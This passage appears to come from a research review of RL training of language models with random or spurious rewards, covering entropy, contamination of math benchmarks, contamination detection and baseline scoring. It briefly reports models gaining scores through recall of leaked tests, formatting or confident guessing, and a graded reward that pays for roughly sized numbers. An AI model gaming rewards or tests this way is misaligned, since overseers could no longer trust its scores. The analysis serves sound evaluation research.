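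In Chen and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. But scores improved in some runs of both kinds, so a gain doesn't require falling entropy. Falling entropy doesn't guarantee a gain either, since in one example they give, a model becomes very certain and settles on worse answers.

Their theory also explains why entropy can rise when clipping is off. For a choice between two options, where the first has probability β, the sign of the average change depends on

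$$\Phi(\beta)=1+(1-2\beta)\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

Without clipping, random updates lower the entropy on average when Φ is positive, which happens for β between 0.176 and 0.824, and raise it outside that range. The earlier example, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, falls outside the range, so its average moved back towards an even split. Unclipped random updates therefore tend to raise the entropy of a model whose entropy is already very low, and clipping works against this.

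### Does it take a strong model?

Chen and colleagues propose that the model's strength relative to its training problems decides the outcome. They offer some evidence and a small theory, and the evidence is better than the theory.

On the original training problems, random rewards with clipping improved R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the solutions of DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 the updates became enormous and the score collapsed. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. On harder training problems from past AIME exams, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated over 20 passes through the data without improving overall. R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from Alibaba, improved steadily at first on the same kind of problems.

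The Llama result shows that gains from random rewards are not limited to Qwen, although ordinary Llama models had got worse under them. Chen and colleagues argue that memorised test problems cannot account for the gains, but they also report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the base model and the teacher of this Llama model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's failure to improve suggests that contamination is not enough to produce a gain, but it may still have helped the models that did improve.

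The theory starts from a group of G rollouts, of which n are correct. With correct rewards, add up how far each correct rollout's reward lies above the group's average:

$$n\left(1-\frac{n}{G}\right)=\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

This is the total push towards correct answers, before the division by the standard deviation. Random rewards give a different total each time. Chen and colleagues call the shortfall "damage" and calculate its average for fair coin tosses:

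$$E[\text{damage}]=\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

They argue that damage shrinks as n grows, so stronger models suffer less and are more likely to improve.

However, the two formulas are identical. The expected push towards correct answers under random rewards is zero for every n, so the average damage equals the full push that correct rewards would have given. Random rewards do little damage to a model that gets 15 of 16 answers right, because correct rewards would have given it only a small push.

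The formula is also symmetric. In a group of 16, the expected damage is 4 with eight correct answers, 3 with either four or twelve, and about 0.9 with either one or fifteen. More correct answers increase the damage until half the group is correct and reduce it after that, so by this measure a very weak model is as safe as a very strong one. Chen and colleagues also prove that, for models above the halfway mark, a shrinking share of the damage comes from groups where rewarded wrong answers outnumber unrewarded right ones as n rises. This changes the make-up of the damage but leaves the average push at zero.

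The model does explain why some scores are more stable than others. When n of the G answers in a group are correct, the push towards correct answers varies by chance, with a variance of n(G − n)/4G. In a group of 16, its standard deviation is 1 with eight correct answers and about 0.5 with fifteen. This fits the reported observation that scores swing widely for language models that start near 50% and change more smoothly for those near 70%. It doesn't explain why scores rise, since a smoother curve can still go down.

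### The same responses and the same coin tosses

*Probe with Participation Trophies* looks for the explanation in the model being trained. Its central experiment separates the model that writes the responses from the model that learns from them, which ordinary reinforcement learning cannot do.

The researchers took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of the main pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, a shorter stage with more carefully chosen data. Each checkpoint generated four responses to each of 500 arithmetic word problems, and coin tosses decided the rewards. Both checkpoints were then trained on both sets of responses, with the same rewards for a given set. The researchers repeated this 16 times with new responses and new tosses. The training did not use clipping.

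The medians below come from the individual scores that the paper lists.

| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Score before | Median score after | Mean gain (points) | Best of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| earlier | earlier | 2.5% | 2.75% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| earlier | later | 13.5% | 11.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| later | earlier | 2.5% | 4.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| later | later | 13.5% | 19.0% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

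Within each pair of learners, the same wrong answers were rewarded and the same right answers were not. The difference between the two learners' results must therefore come from the learners themselves, not from better responses or luckier tosses. The last row is also the best evidence in this literature that the average can rise without clipping, as 13 of the 16 runs ended above their starting score.

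The second row shows why the best run is a poor summary. One run went from 13.5% to 80%, but the median run got slightly worse. Much of the mean gain of 4.5 points came from that one run.

The statistics support a weaker claim than the table suggests. The researchers planned six tests in advance, and only one was significant after correction for multiple testing. In that test, both checkpoints learned from the earlier checkpoint's responses, and the later checkpoint's score changed more, whether up or down. The tests for a larger gain were not significant. A separate estimate puts the later checkpoint's advantage in mean gain between 3 and 19 points with its own responses, and between −5 and +15 points with the earlier checkpoint's.

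The starting scores have another problem. These models often invent a new question after answering the first, and the main answer extractor may then pick up a number from the invented question. A second extractor, which ignores everything after the model begins a new question, scored the earlier checkpoint at 41.5% before training and the later one at 14.5%. By this measure, the checkpoint that had seemed weaker was much stronger. Training with random rewards then lowered the earlier checkpoint's average to between 21% and 29%, depending on the responses, and raised the later checkpoint's to between 38% and 39%. The two checkpoints still respond differently, but these scores don't support the claim that the more accurate one benefits. Some of the change may come from where the model stops writing and how it presents its answer.

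### Training on gibberish

A second experiment kept the model fixed and changed the questions. The researchers trained a checkpoint from the end of OLMo-2's mid-training on prompts whose question was a string of random tokens. One condition kept the instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning, while the other made the whole prompt random. Each condition was run with 32 seeds and tested on real word problems.

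With the instruction, the best run's score rose from about 20.5% to 68.5%, although the model had seen no real questions in training. Without it, no run scored above 23% at any evaluation. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the prompt brings out useful behaviour, which random updates then sometimes strengthen.

With the instruction, however, the mean score fell three points during training, to 17.5%. Four of the 32 runs gained more than ten points, and eight fell to 5% or less. Training on real word problems did no better. The mean was 14.0%, with three runs gaining more than ten points and 15 falling to 5% or less. With completely random prompts, the mean was almost unchanged at 20.4%.

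The instruction made the model's score change more, by an average of 12.6 points up or down, compared with 1.1 without it. That difference is far too large to be chance, but the experiment does not establish that the instruction makes improvement more likely. The two kinds of prompt also differed in other ways, since the completely random ones excluded digits and words such as "answer" and "solve".

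### Reachability and the three stages of pretraining

*Probe with Participation Trophies* attributes these differences to what it calls reachability, the highest average score that training can attain from a given checkpoint within a fixed budget and a fixed set of permitted methods. If the permitted methods never use correct answers, reachability minus the starting score measures how much the model can improve using its existing knowledge, without feedback. Random-reward training is one such method, so its average gain is a lower bound on that improvement.

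To see how this property develops, the researchers trained 37 OLMo-2 checkpoints on arithmetic with both kinds of reward, and they describe three stages:

- **Dormant:** after 34 billion tokens, neither correct nor random rewards helped. The mean gains were 0.4 and 0.5 points.
- **Receptive:** by the end of the main pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average to a starting score of 2.5%. Random rewards added 4.3.
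- **Autodidactic (self-taught):** 5 billion tokens into mid-training, random rewards added 26.8 points on average to a starting score of 13.5%. Four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%.

The step from the first stage to the second is well supported, and it shows that a starting score can be a poor guide to the score after training. Two checkpoints from early in pretraining both scored 3.5%. After training with correct rewards, the four runs from one checkpoint averaged about 5%, and the four from the other averaged about 31%.

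The evidence for the third stage is much weaker. The 26.8 points come from the best of twelve mid-training checkpoints. The mean gain exceeded ten points at only three of them and was negative at four, with a low of −11.8. The average over all twelve was about 3.7 points. Later checkpoints did not respond better than earlier ones, although one would expect them to if the model had entered a new stage. The OLMo-3 results give some support, since its last checkpoint rose from 30% to a mean of 47.7% over eight runs. SmolLM2, a smaller model, never got beyond the second stage.

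Some features of the design also make the third stage hard to interpret. OLMo-2's mid-training data include word problems in the style of the test, so the later checkpoints are simply more familiar with the task. The random-reward runs contained a small additional term in the objective that the correct-reward runs lacked. It doesn't depend on correctness, but it could give the updates a direction of its own. (The experiment with shared responses left this term out.)

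The paper's main charts show the best run at each checkpoint, although it defines reachability by the average. Picking the best run requires checking the answers, which brings back the information about correctness that random rewards were meant to exclude. The paper calculates that choosing among eight runs can convey up to three bits of this information, and that one bit is enough to tell a perfect run from a poor one. An earlier sweep of 1,224 runs over many settings is a better guide to the odds. About 11% of those runs gained more than ten points.

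### Which explanations can be true together?

Most of these mechanisms are compatible. Random updates change the model in no consistent direction, and clipping, when it acts, slightly reinforces what the model already does. The starting model determines how easily its behaviour shifts and whether a shift raises the score. In this account, falling entropy is an effect of clipping rather than a separate cause. This combination would explain the large differences between seeds and between models. It would also explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves more reliably than most models, since its most common behaviour already works well.

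Some of the specific claims do conflict:

- Shao and colleagues found dependable gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B only with clipping, and Chen and colleagues found gains more often without it. Both can't be right about the same model in general, though either could be right about a particular prompt and software.
- Oertell and colleagues saw GRPO go up or down depending on the seed, where Shao and colleagues saw it go up consistently.
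- If stronger models benefit more, an OLMo-2 checkpoint that starts at 13.5% should not gain 26.8 points on average. The claim may survive if the second answer extractor gives a truer picture of strength, but that extractor ranked the checkpoint that benefited below the one that didn't.
- Lower entropy cannot be the general cause if scores also rise while entropy is rising.

The first two disagreements are about averages, and a few runs per condition can't settle them. Chen and colleagues average over at most six runs. A convincing test would train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one prompt with several dozen seeds, with and without clipping, and report the mean and the spread. If the mean rose only with clipping, clipping's ratchet effect would be the likely cause. If it rose in both conditions, the cause would have to be in the model.

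The mechanism only explains why a model does more of something it could already do. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that may be reasoning in code or recalling problems it had seen before the test.

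## Were the test problems already in the training data?

Language models learn from text on the web, where people post competition problems with their solutions. A test problem in that text can raise a model's score both before and after reinforcement learning. This contamination therefore inflates a reported gain only if reinforcement learning makes the model better at recalling what it has already seen. Wu and colleagues argue that training with random rewards has this effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They have strong evidence that the model had seen the tests, but weaker evidence that recall explains the gains.

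### Completing a problem from its opening words

Outsiders can't search Qwen's training data, so Wu and colleagues looked for traces of the tests in the model's output. They cut each problem off after 80%, 60% or 40% of its text and let the model continue, with greedy decoding and no chat template (the markers that normally surround a user's question). They used two measures:

- **Partial-prompt completion rate:** the share of problems for which the model writes the missing text word for word. A softer version, ROUGE-L, measures how much wording the two texts share in the same order.
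- **Partial-prompt answer accuracy:** the share of problems for which the continuation contains the right final answer, although the model saw only part of the question.

One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given these words, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which asks how many values of n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B wrote a different question, about divisors.

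The table shows the word-for-word completions. LiveMathBench here is the May 2025 version, which is newer than both models.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | 60% shown | 40% shown | Llama3.1-8B, 80% shown | 60% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% | 17.8% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 55.4% | 42.2% | 36.1% | 4.8% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |
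| Minerva Math | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0% | 2.2% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% |

The AIME 2025 problems did not exist when Alibaba released Qwen2.5, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B still completed five of the 30 when given 80% of the text, and Llama completed three. The last fifth of a problem is often easy to guess because many AIME problems end with a stock request such as "Find m + n." Completions at 80% are therefore weak evidence of leakage on their own. At 60%, neither model completed any problem from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so guessing probably doesn't explain how Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 give the clearest comparison because they share a format. Given 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six problems from 2024 and none from 2025.

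The answers support the same conclusion, although one of the published comparisons is unfair. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly. Wu and colleagues contrast this with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B, but in this set-up that model answered only 1.6% correctly even when given the complete problems. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct is a better reference. It kept about a third of its accuracy when the problems were truncated (43.6% to 15.0%), while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three-quarters (72.2% to 53.6%).

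For AIME, averages over 16 samples are more informative than single answers. On the 2024 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 18.3% when given the full text of each problem and 14.6% when given only the first 60%. On the 2025 problems, it averaged 6.9% and 0.8%, respectively. Removing the last 40% of the text made little difference to the 2024 score, as one would expect if the model was recalling most of the problems it got right.

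### A test the model cannot have seen

To find out what random rewards do without leakage, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems, which they call RandomCalculation. It starts from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes made out of them. To build an expression with *i* steps, it takes two shorter expressions whose steps add up to *i* − 1 and joins them by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. There are 1,000 problems for each length from one to 20 steps. A five-step example is:

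$$45^2-\frac{94}{6}\Big/\Big(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5}-35^3\Big)+81^2 = 8586.00036544592$$

A model will rarely get every decimal right, so a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise would give it almost nothing to learn from. Wu and colleagues used a graded reward instead, where *a* is the model's answer, *b* is the true one and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

$$r=1-0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1)-0.5\,\min\Big(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\varepsilon},\,1\Big)$$

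For the example above, an answer of 8586 gets a reward of 0.9998. An answer of 9000 is off by more than 400 but still gets 0.48, because its relative error is only about 5%. A model can therefore get nearly half the reward by ending with a readable number of roughly the right size.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on the five-step and ten-step problems, with 700 problems for training and 300 for validation each time. The results depended on the reward:

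- **Correct (graded) rewards:** the score rose steadily. It eventually passed the best of 16 attempts by the base model, averaged over the problems.
- **Random rewards:** training was unstable. The score stayed near its starting level or made small, unsteady gains on the five-step problems, and these faded on the ten-step ones.
- **Inverted rewards**, which pay more for worse answers: the score collapsed quickly.

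Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also needed correct rewards to improve. Under spurious rewards it ended below its starting level.

### Does contamination explain the gains from random rewards?

Wu and colleagues consider whether Qwen's gains on MATH-500 come from leaked problems or from strong mathematical ability. They reason that if ability were the cause, training with random rewards should also improve its performance on problems that hadn't leaked. They find no such improvement, so they conclude that leakage must be the cause.

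That inference needs a test that differs from MATH-500 only in being uncontaminated, and RandomCalculation differs in several other ways. It requires long, exact arithmetic and almost no interpretation of a question. Random rewards make Qwen2.5-Math-7B write more code, a habit that helps on MATH-500 but may help little when the hard part is dividing by hand. RandomCalculation's score is an average graded reward, which can't be compared with an accuracy. The training problems changed along with the test problems, so either change could explain the flat result. Random-reward runs also vary so much between seeds that results on two problem sets can't exclude a modest average gain.

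A better comparison keeps the training the same and changes only the test. Shao and colleagues also tested their models on AIME 2025, where training with random rewards barely helped. This supports contamination as the explanation, but AIME 2025 is also much harder than MATH-500, which could explain the result on its own. Testing on new problems as easy as those in MATH-500 would separate the two explanations. So would splitting MATH-500 by whether the base model can complete each problem word for word. If recall is the cause, the gains should come mainly from the problems it can complete.

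Random rewards can raise a score without leakage. *Probe with Participation Trophies* found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about spurious rewards and related methods after testing tasks with no sign of leakage. Neither result shows how much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain on MATH-500 comes from recall.

Wu and colleagues also found that, after training with random rewards, the model's MATH-500 answers shared much of their wording with its answers from before training (a ROUGE-L of 0.60), while its answers to ten-step calculations shared much less (0.25). The model gave high probabilities to the numbers in its MATH-500 answers both before and after training, but its probabilities for the numbers in the calculations were less consistent. They argue that if clipping strengthens tokens that are already likely, it will strengthen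 memorised answers.

Both observations have more ordinary explanations. The answer at the end of a sound solution is usually obvious from the line before it, whether or not the model has seen the problem. In a long calculation with decimals, the next digit is harder to predict, and one different digit early on changes the rest of the calculation. The original explanation also depends on clipping, and later experiments cast doubt on how much clipping matters.

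Recall and code reasoning may overlap. When Qwen2.5 models continued truncated test problems, some of their solutions contained valid Python code. Wu and colleagues take this to suggest that the training data paired the problems with detailed worked solutions. If some of those solutions used code, a reward that increases code use would also make the model's output more like the text it had memorised.

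### Looking for memorised answers inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside the network for evidence that the model was recalling memorized answers. They ask why the base model scored so low if, as the contamination account holds, it had already memorized the answers. They propose that spurious rewards activate a route to stored answers that the base model rarely uses. To find that route, they compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards.

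Their first evidence is perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model:

$$\text{perplexity}=\Big(\frac{1}{p_1}\cdot\frac{1}{p_2}\cdots\frac{1}{p_T}\Big)^{1/T}$$

Here the answer has *T* tokens, and $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to token *t* after the prompt and the earlier tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. During 150 steps of training on incorrect labels, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text rose. On LiveMathBench both stayed high, and in Llama and OLMo models both rose. Yan and colleagues call the pattern in Qwen a "Perplexity Paradox" and interpret it as recall taking over from reasoning. The pattern fits that interpretation, but answer perplexity would also fall if the model became more confident in answers it could work out. And GRPO trains a model on its responses, not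 on the questions, so getting worse at predicting question text may not mean much.

Yan and colleagues next searched for the layers responsible. Each layer of a language model contains a sub-network called an MLP, which many researchers regard as a store of facts. Copying the trained model's MLP activity into the base model recovered much of the accuracy up to layers 18–20, but much less from layer 21. They conclude that layers 18–20 trigger the recall of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it.

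To test this, they put the base model's MLP weights back into parts of the trained model and measured accuracy on the problems they classed as leaked:

| Model | MATH-500, "leaked" problems | Minerva Math, "leaked" problems |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on spurious rewards | 98% | 88% |
| Same, with layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Same, with layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| Base model | 78% | 50% |

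Resetting layers 18–20 removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added on MATH-500, so something in those layers clearly contributes to the gain. It is much less clear that this is memory of the test problems, mainly because Yan and colleagues define a leaked problem as one that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Any improvement fits that definition, including one from better formatting or more use of code. The base model also scored 78% on these problems, although by definition it should have got them all wrong. The two measurements presumably used different settings, in which case the base model could already solve most of the "leaked" problems under the right conditions.

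Yan and colleagues treat Minerva Math as contaminated because its score changed so much under spurious rewards. But in the audit by Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of the test's 272 problems when given the first 60% of each, and Llama completed none. If that audit is right, the large gain on Minerva Math is evidence against leakage as the general cause. The proposed route also isn't sufficient to produce the gain. When Yan and colleagues kept the trained weights in layers 18–22 and reset all the others, accuracy on the Minerva problems was 46%, below the base model's 50%.

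The most useful part of the study is an audit that alters the model's activity only when a problem appears to have been in the training data. A detector scores the activity in layer 19, and when the score is high enough, the researchers halve the activity of 50 selected neurons. On the 128 MATH-500 problems that had gone from wrong to right, the detector was triggered 79 times and the model lost 19 of its correct answers. The detector was never triggered on AIME 2025, LiveMathBench or a third recent test, and was triggered three times in 100 on a fourth.

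By this measure, about 15% of the new correct answers on MATH-500 depend on the suspected route. If that route really is recall, 15% is a rough lower bound, because halving a few neurons may not block recall completely. The unchanged scores on the recent tests show that the detector is selective, but the intervention hardly ever took place there, so those scores don't rule out that the neurons also matter for ordinary reasoning.

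Another result is more direct evidence of recall. Training on spurious rewards also made the model better at completing and answering truncated versions of the MATH-500 problems that had gone from wrong to right, but it did not do so on LiveMathBench. Yan and colleagues still found a small gain on complete LiveMathBench problems, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute this gain to better formatting and to abilities the model already had. Both could also contribute to the gains on MATH-500.

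### Leakage controls in Olmo 3

Developers usually look for leaked problems by searching the training data for n-grams (runs of consecutive words) that also appear in the test problems. This catches copies, but it can miss a problem that someone has reworded or independently reinvented. The Olmo 3 corpus is public, so outsiders can check it for leaked problems that the developers' search missed.

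One group used numerical representations of meaning to search a 1% sample of Olmo 3 Instruct's pretraining text, and all of its later training data, for text similar to test problems. A language model then judged whether the 100 closest matches to each problem included a duplicate in meaning. There was at least one for every problem they checked from MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and for 76% of the problems from the programming site Codeforces. The group also found exact copies of 70% of ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, in the reinforcement-learning data. *Olmo 3* reports that its 7-billion-parameter Instruct model rose from 28.4% to 32.9% on ZebraLogic during reinforcement learning, so some of that rise could come from the model recalling puzzles it had trained on.

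The same group measured how much reworded duplicates can raise a score. They used MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, because they had found no trace of it in the Olmo 3 data. They took 10,000 ordinary training examples, replaced 500 with reworded versions of half the MuSR problems, and fine-tuned three models on the result. Compared with models trained only on clean examples, the scores changed as follows:

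| Model | Gain on the duplicated half (points) | Gain on the other half (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | +16.9 | +11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.2 | +9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +15.3 | +11.4 |

Most of the benefit carried over to problems with no duplicate in the training data, so these models had learned how to solve MuSR-style problems in addition to learning particular answers. Olmo 3 did not improve on a related test of detective stories, so what it learned was narrow. This kind of leakage is hard to control for because training on one half of a test can also raise scores on the half held back. The effect may differ in size for competition mathematics. In a separate experiment, training on reworded logic puzzles hardly raised the score and sometimes lowered it. Duplicates seen late in training, as here, may also have a larger effect than the same number scattered through trillions of tokens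 of pretraining.

The Olmo 3 team took more care than usual in its experiments that start reinforcement learning from the base model. They filtered the training problems against both the evaluation tests and the pretraining data, which left about 13,300 mathematics problems. They also used this data for a control run with random rewards. No benchmark improved, which they took as a sign that the tests had not leaked.

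That result counts as evidence against large-scale leakage only if random rewards would have raised the score of a contaminated Olmo model. One could check this by training a copy of the base model on the test problems, applying the same random rewards and seeing whether its score rises. The duplicates found in the Olmo 3 data come from programming and logic tests, so they don't contradict the team's conclusion about mathematics.

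### Can anyone detect contamination after training?

Most detectors of leaked test problems rely on a model giving higher probabilities to text it has seen. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether these detectors still work after reinforcement learning in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on data that included solutions to half the problems from each of six tests, then trained it on clean problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. A detector's AUROC is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen leaked problem above a randomly chosen unleaked one, so 50% is no better than guessing. "Loss" below is a simple detector based on the model's own probabilities, and LiRA also uses a reference model.

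| Stage | Average score, clean fine-tuning | Average score, leaked fine-tuning | Loss, AUROC | LiRA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 38.4% | 47.2% | 75.5% | 89.1% |
| After GRPO | 40.5% | 45.6% | 61.3% | 80.1% |

After GRPO, both detectors were less accurate, but the contaminated model still had an advantage. Wang and colleagues report a remaining advantage of 7.1 points, but they compare the contaminated model after GRPO with the clean model before GRPO. The advantage over the clean model after GRPO is 5.0 points, down from 8.8. In a longer run of 156 steps, the accuracy of the detectors that need no reference model fell nearly to chance.

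Clipping seems to hide the contamination. Without clipping, GRPO reduced the AUROC of the Loss detector by only 2.2 points, compared with 14.2 with clipping. Wang and colleagues explain that clipped training raises the model's confidence in correct answers more on unseen problems than on seen ones, which closes the gap that the detectors measure.

Leakage at the very end of training is even harder to detect. Fine-tuning DeepSeek's distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model on test problems with full solutions raised its average score from 48.4% to 60.1%. Almost every detector performed near chance, and LiRA reached only 61%.

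Test problems can also leak into the reinforcement-learning stage. Wang and colleagues found that this made no clear difference to scores after short training. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a detector for such leaks, called Self-Critique. The model answers a problem, then is shown its answer and asked to solve the problem a different way. The detector compares how the model's uncertainty varies from token to token in the two responses. If the patterns are very similar, the model probably saw the problem in training and cannot depart from the reasoning that was rewarded.

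Tao and colleagues report that their detector, Self-Critique, improves AUROC by up to 30% over existing detectors, where the older methods were close to guessing. Their tests included AIME 2024 and 2025, with 15 leaked and 15 clean problems from each year. With so few problems, an AUROC near chance has a standard error of about 11 points. The detector also requires access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

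The simple completion test also becomes less able to detect contamination after a model is trained further. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The base version of Qwen3-8B completed 32.0% of the problems word for word, while the finished version, after Alibaba's further training, completed 5.8%, not far above Llama3.1-8B's 3.8%. Someone who tested only the finished model could have concluded that it was nearly uncontaminated. Open RLVR researchers can easily avoid this problem, because they can usually download the base model and test it before they train it.

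## Was the starting model scored fairly?

A base model's score can be too high if test problems leaked into its training data, or too low if the test set-up was badly chosen. In the second case, a run that only teaches the model the expected format can appear to have improved its reasoning.

### How a base model loses points

A base model is trained to continue text, so it may respond to a question with something other than an answer. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 mathematics questions with no added text, and had another model judge whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models always answered. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a suitable template around the question.

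Four parts of the set-up can lower a base model's score:

- **Prompt template:** the fixed text around the question, such as the markers of a chat and an instruction to put the answer in a box. A model that rarely saw this text in pretraining may write worse answers when it appears.
- **Token limit:** a response that reaches the limit before it gives an answer counts as wrong. Base models often don't stop by themselves. In Lyu's tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B ran into a limit of 2,048 tokens on 98.7% of questions.
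- **Temperature:** a higher temperature should cost the most accuracy for a model that spreads its probability widely. The effect can be small. Wu and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 72.2% on MATH-500 with greedy decoding and at 68.5% when they averaged 16 samples at temperature 0.7.
- **Answer extraction:** the model may state the right answer in a place where the extractor doesn't look.

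The template, the limit and the temperature change what the model writes, whereas the extractor only affects which answer is taken from the output for scoring. Anyone with the stored outputs can therefore fix an extraction error, but fixing the other errors requires running the model again.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, argues that many studies give the trained model a larger testing budget than the base model, and that training can turn abstentions into confident answers. On a test with no penalty for wrong answers, a model that starts guessing will gain some points without learning any mathematics.

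### Seven papers with low base scores

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised the problem in May 2025 in an essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. They picked seven papers that had attracted a lot of attention on social media, including three that reward a model for its own confidence, the paper on training with one example, and *Spurious Rewards*. They compared the score each paper gave its base model with the score in Qwen's official releases or in the standardised tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, and did not run any models themselves.

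Most of the seven papers reported a lower score for the base model than the reference score. In several cases, the trained model also scored below the reference score for its own base model. Chandak and colleagues conclude that it is unclear how much these methods improve a model, since better prompts, sampling settings and answer parsing might produce the same gains without training.

One of the essay's examples is Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues used a starting score of 49.4%, while the standardised score was 64.3%. A reader who checked both scores found the lower one believable, because Qwen's own report gives the model 55.4% on MATH. The essayists replied that Qwen's figure is for the full MATH test, not the 500-problem subset, and that two other papers, one of them *SimpleRL-Zoo*, put the model at about 64% on MATH-500.

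The same reader made a more serious objection. The comparison corrects the score before training but leaves the score after training as it was. Suppose the original set-up costs the base model $c_0$ points and the trained model $c_1$ points. Then

$$\text{corrected gain}=\text{reported gain}-(c_0-c_1)$$

If a better set-up adds 15 points to both models, the gain stays the same, but if it adds them only to the base model, the gain shrinks by 15 points. Chandak and colleagues' numbers are consistent with both cases.

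They agreed that retesting both models in one reliable set-up would be best, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained models. They asked researchers to publish checkpoints and the individual outputs behind each score. They also restated their main point by asking whether training improves reasoning if different sampling settings can also raise accuracy. The reader suggested a milder reading of the essay, in which the seven papers offer too little evidence for their conclusions but the conclusions aren't necessarily likely to be wrong. The essay by itself supports only this milder reading.

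The missing checkpoints for at least one of the papers have since become available. The Spurious Rewards project page now links to trained models, and Yan and colleagues used one of them in their search for memorised answers.

### What the prompt does to Qwen2.5-Math-7B

The gap between 49% and 64% is easy to reproduce without training anything. Besides the bare question, Liu and colleagues tested the model with three kinds of prompt: Qwen's own chat template, which tells the model to reason step by step and box the answer; the template from *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes a conversation between a user and an assistant who thinks before answering; and a prompt with four solved examples. Other groups have tried more variants, and the table collects the MATH-500 results.

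| Prompt for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 template | 0.0% | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen chat template | 49.4% | Shao and colleagues |
| Qwen chat template | 50.6% | Liu and colleagues, Wu and colleagues |
| Four solved examples | 61.6% | Liu and colleagues |
| Standardised set-up | 64.3% | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Qwen template plus "Let's solve this using Python." | 64.4% | Shao and colleagues |
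| Meaningless placeholder text | about 69% | Spurious Rewards team |
| Question alone | 69.0% | Liu and colleagues |
| Question alone | 72.2% | Wu and colleagues |

Three groups agree to within about a point on the score with Qwen's template, so 49.4% is accurate for this model with this prompt, but it understates what the model can do. The "lorem ipsum" placeholder text raised the score by 19.4 points and even scored higher than the prompts used by Zeng and colleagues and by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Since placeholder text gives no helpful instructions, a lack of them does not explain the low score under the default prompt.

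Liu and colleagues suggest that Alibaba pretrained its Qwen2.5-Math models on questions followed directly by their answers. A question on its own would then look like the start of familiar text, and a chat template would break that pattern. Qwen's report does say that the pretraining data included question-and-answer pairs from chat models, but nobody outside the company can check how they were formatted. If this guess is right, Qwen2.5-Math had already been trained to answer questions to some extent, even though it is called a "base model".

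The zero in the first row is the extreme case. A researcher who trained and tested with the DeepSeek template could report a gain of about 70 points just by restoring the model to its score without a template. Liu and colleagues say that the mismatch between template and model destroys an ability, which reinforcement learning then rebuilds.

Other models are also sensitive to the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 67.6% to 40.0% when Wu and colleagues added its chat template. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that the prompt also made a large difference to the much bigger Qwen2.5-32B. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), a study of a different subject, left out chat templates because they lowered accuracy on all six models it tested.

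The remaining gain in *Spurious Rewards* depends on which of these base scores we subtract. The next table compares the scores after 300 steps with three of those base scores.

| Training reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% | Gain over 72.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 | +6.3 |
| Majority vote | 76.5% | +27.1 | +12.2 | +4.3 |
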